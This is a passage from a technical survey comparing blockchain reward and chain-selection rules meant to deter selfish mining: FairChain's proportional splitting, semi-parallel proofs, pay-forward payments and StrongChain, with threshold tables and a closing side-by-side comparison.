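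Aumayr and colleagues replace the equal split with one proportional to each miner's share of the recorded work at that height. Their design, now called FairChain, uses workshares, the same kind of near misses as in tevador's second proposal for Monero. Workshares don't influence which chain miners extend.

In their computation, half of the other miners join A's branch in a tie, and the recording window is six blocks. Deviating becomes profitable at 35% of the power under equal splitting and at 38% under proportional splitting. A miner with 38% of the power gets 40% of the rewards under equal splitting and its fair share under proportional splitting. Shortening the window to three blocks lowers the proportional threshold to 33%, while lengthening it to nine leaves the reported threshold at 38%. The two rules converge as A approaches half of the power, because a proportional split is then nearly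 equal.

Aumayr and colleagues also prove that FairChain is an approximate equilibrium for any minority miner, using almost the same argument as for FruitChains. The proof needs similarly long windows, so it doesn't cover the six-block version.

The 38% figure assumes that miners know exactly how the power is divided. If A has 35%, estimating the others' power to within 3% takes about 10,200 workshares per height, or 800 kilobytes, and the estimate can still fall short by more than 3% up to 5% of the time. Miners can delete this data once they have settled the rewards.

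Quai, a blockchain that launched in January 2025 and uses the design, aims for three workshares per block and allows at most nine. FairChain measures work by the number of zeros at the start of a hash, so a workshare counts almost as much as a block. If a contested height had one block from each side and three workshares, a miner with 30% of the hash power would get about 38% of the height's reward on average. That is closer to a proportional share (30%) than to an equal one (50%), but the computation assumes a different split.

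Splitting rewards also lets a miner hurt others. To keep a transaction out of the record, a miner can threaten to contest any block that includes it, and under an equal split each contest takes half of the victim's reward. In Aumayr and colleagues' comparison, FruitChains limits this damage best against miners with up to 25% of the mining power, and proportional splitting limits it best against larger miners.

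### When splitting helps the attacker

An equal split guarantees A half of a contested reward, which is more than a badly connected miner can expect from a tie under Bitcoin's rule. There, A's branch gets the next block with probability α + γ(1 − α). This is less than one half, and splitting therefore pays A more, whenever

γ < (1/2 − α)/(1 − α).

For a miner with 30% of the power, the limit is about 0.29. Qubic would have been on the favourable side of it, because its blocks usually reached other miners second. At γ = 0, A wins a tie under Bitcoin's rule with probability α, so a proportional split gives A exactly what it would have earned on average.

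The same effect appears in the semi-parallel protocol of Doger and Ulukus, where a block consists of many small proofs of work, for example 50, arranged almost in a line. Two proofs can occupy the same position, and they then share its reward. If A hides one proof and the others find a competing one, the next honest miner includes both. That branch now contains two proofs, so A needs three hidden proofs to override it outright.

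Doger and Ulukus computed A's best strategy and found that their protocol resists withholding better than Bitcoin when γ is at least 0.3. When γ is lower, Bitcoin does slightly better against miners with more than 29% of the mining power. The formula above gives almost the same γ, 0.296, as the limit for a 29% miner.

Their protocol penalises only the two proofs that share a position. Tailstorm, an earlier design with many parallel proofs, instead lowers the reward of every proof in a block when the proofs branch. Everyone loses equally, so the penalty doesn't change anyone's share or deter a miner who cares about its share. Doger and Ulukus describe an attack in which an attacker hides its proofs, completes the block privately and starts on the next one while the others are still searching for replacements. With 50 proofs per block, the attack is profitable for any miner with more than 2%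 of the power, and a miner with 30% gets about 42% of the rewards.

### Paying the next miner

In *Blockchain Mining Games with Pay Forward* (Koutsoupias, Lazos and colleagues, 2019), a miner can leave an amount w, measured in block rewards, for whoever finds the next block on top of its own.

Suppose A is large and everybody else mines honestly and pays w. If A also mines honestly, it collects w whenever it finds a block directly after someone else's, which happens for a fraction α(1 − α) of all blocks. If A keeps starting forks, it collects w less often, so a large enough w makes honest mining A's best reply.

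| | Threshold without payments | Threshold with payments |
|---|---|---|
| A must publish every block at once | At least 36.1%, about 42% in experiments | 50% |
| A may withhold blocks | At least 30.8%, about 33% in experiments | At least 34.4%, about 38% in experiments |

These results assume that everyone knows when a hidden block exists, and they don't restore fair shares. An honest A earns α + α(1 − α)w per block, so with 40% of the power and a w of 0.1 it gets 42.4% of the rewards. The other miners are paying A to cooperate, and as a group they would be better off not paying. A could attack and still collect the payments, so honest mining has to earn it at least as much as attacking would without the payments.

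A single small miner may still prefer to pay, because A targets blocks that leave nothing for the next miner. If A has 40% of the power, it displaces such a block about 20% of the time, so a small miner does better by paying if w is below roughly 0.11. When miners cannot withhold blocks, Koutsoupias and colleagues find an equilibrium in which all small miners pay, as long as A has at most 44% of the power and gives up once the rival branch is eight blocks long. They don't establish an equilibrium when miners can withhold blocks.

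### Several attackers at once

An equilibrium test considers only one deviator, but Perešíni and colleagues simulated up to seven selfish miners acting independently under Bitcoin's rule, FruitChains and StrongChain. StrongChain changes both payment and chain selection, because near misses earn a small reward and add to a branch's weight.

The table gives the power that each attacker needs to profit, if all have the same amount.

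| Attackers | Bitcoin | StrongChain | FruitChains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, losing every propagation race | 33% | 46% | 38% |
| 2 | 21% | 32% | 38% |
| 3 | 19% | 24% | 25% |
| 5 | 14% | 17% | 17% |
| 7 | 11% | 13% | 13% |

Perešíni and colleagues rank StrongChain first, but FruitChains does better in their results when there are two or three attackers. In most of their cases with several attackers, the attackers together have more than half of the mining power. For example, seven attackers with 13% each would leave only 9% for honest miners. Among these cases, honest miners have a majority only for Bitcoin with two attackers.

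The attackers use only Eyal and Sirer's strategy, adapted to each protocol, so the true thresholds may be lower. They probably are for FruitChains, since Zhang and Preneel searched for the best strategy and found that a miner who loses every propagation race earns more under FruitChains than under Bitcoin's rule. The simulation also rewards both blocks and fruits, whereas in the original design the rewards go to fruits.

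### All the rules side by side

Miners can adopt most chain-selection rules without changing which blocks are valid. But a new reward rule changes which payments to miners are valid, so the whole network has to enforce it.

The percentages below come from different kinds of evidence. An equilibrium proof covers every strategy in its model, a computed threshold covers a restricted set of strategies, and a threshold for selfish mining covers only that strategy.

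| Rule | What it changes | Guarantee | Power bound | Main assumptions | Cost of deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin's first-seen rule | Nothing | Exact equilibrium | 30.8% proved, just under 33.3% computed | Instant delivery, and A loses every propagation race | None |
| Private coin tosses | Ties | Raised threshold for well-connected miners only | 23.2% computed | Instant delivery | Small software change |
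| Preference for the newest block | Ties | Raised threshold | About 30% to 32% for selfish mining | Known limits on delay or clock error | Near-miss messages or accurate clocks |
| Publish or Perish | Weight of late blocks | Smaller gains for large miners | At most 26.8% with random ties | Honest blocks arrive on time | Extra block headers |
| Inertial mining | Lead needed to switch | Exact equilibrium | Below 50%, with a lead that depends on the largest miner | Instant delivery, shared randomness, equal block rewards | A source of randomness and longer accidental forks |
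| FruitChains | What earns rewards | Approximate equilibrium | Below 50% | Limited delay, fixed difficulty, long windows | New block format, rewards settle after days |
| Colordag | Block structure and rewards | ε-sure equilibrium | Below 50% | Limited delay, limited lifetime, very long stretches | New protocol |
| Equal splitting | Rewards at a contested height | Raised threshold | 35% computed | Six-block window, half of the others join A in a tie | New reward rule |
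| Proportional splitting | Rewards at a contested height | Raised threshold, approximate equilibrium with long windows | 38% computed, below 50% with long windows | As for equal splitting, plus accurate power estimates | New reward rule and workshares |
| Semi-parallel proofs | Block structure and rewards | Better than Bitcoin if γ is at least 0.3 | Depends on γ | Small proofs spread quickly | New protocol |
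| Pay forward | Payments between miners | Honest mining is the large miner's best reply | 34.4% proved, about 38% in experiments | Everyone knows of hidden blocks, and the others pay | Small miners give up income |
| StrongChain | Branch weight and rewards | Raised threshold | 46% for selfish mining | A loses every propagation race | New block format |
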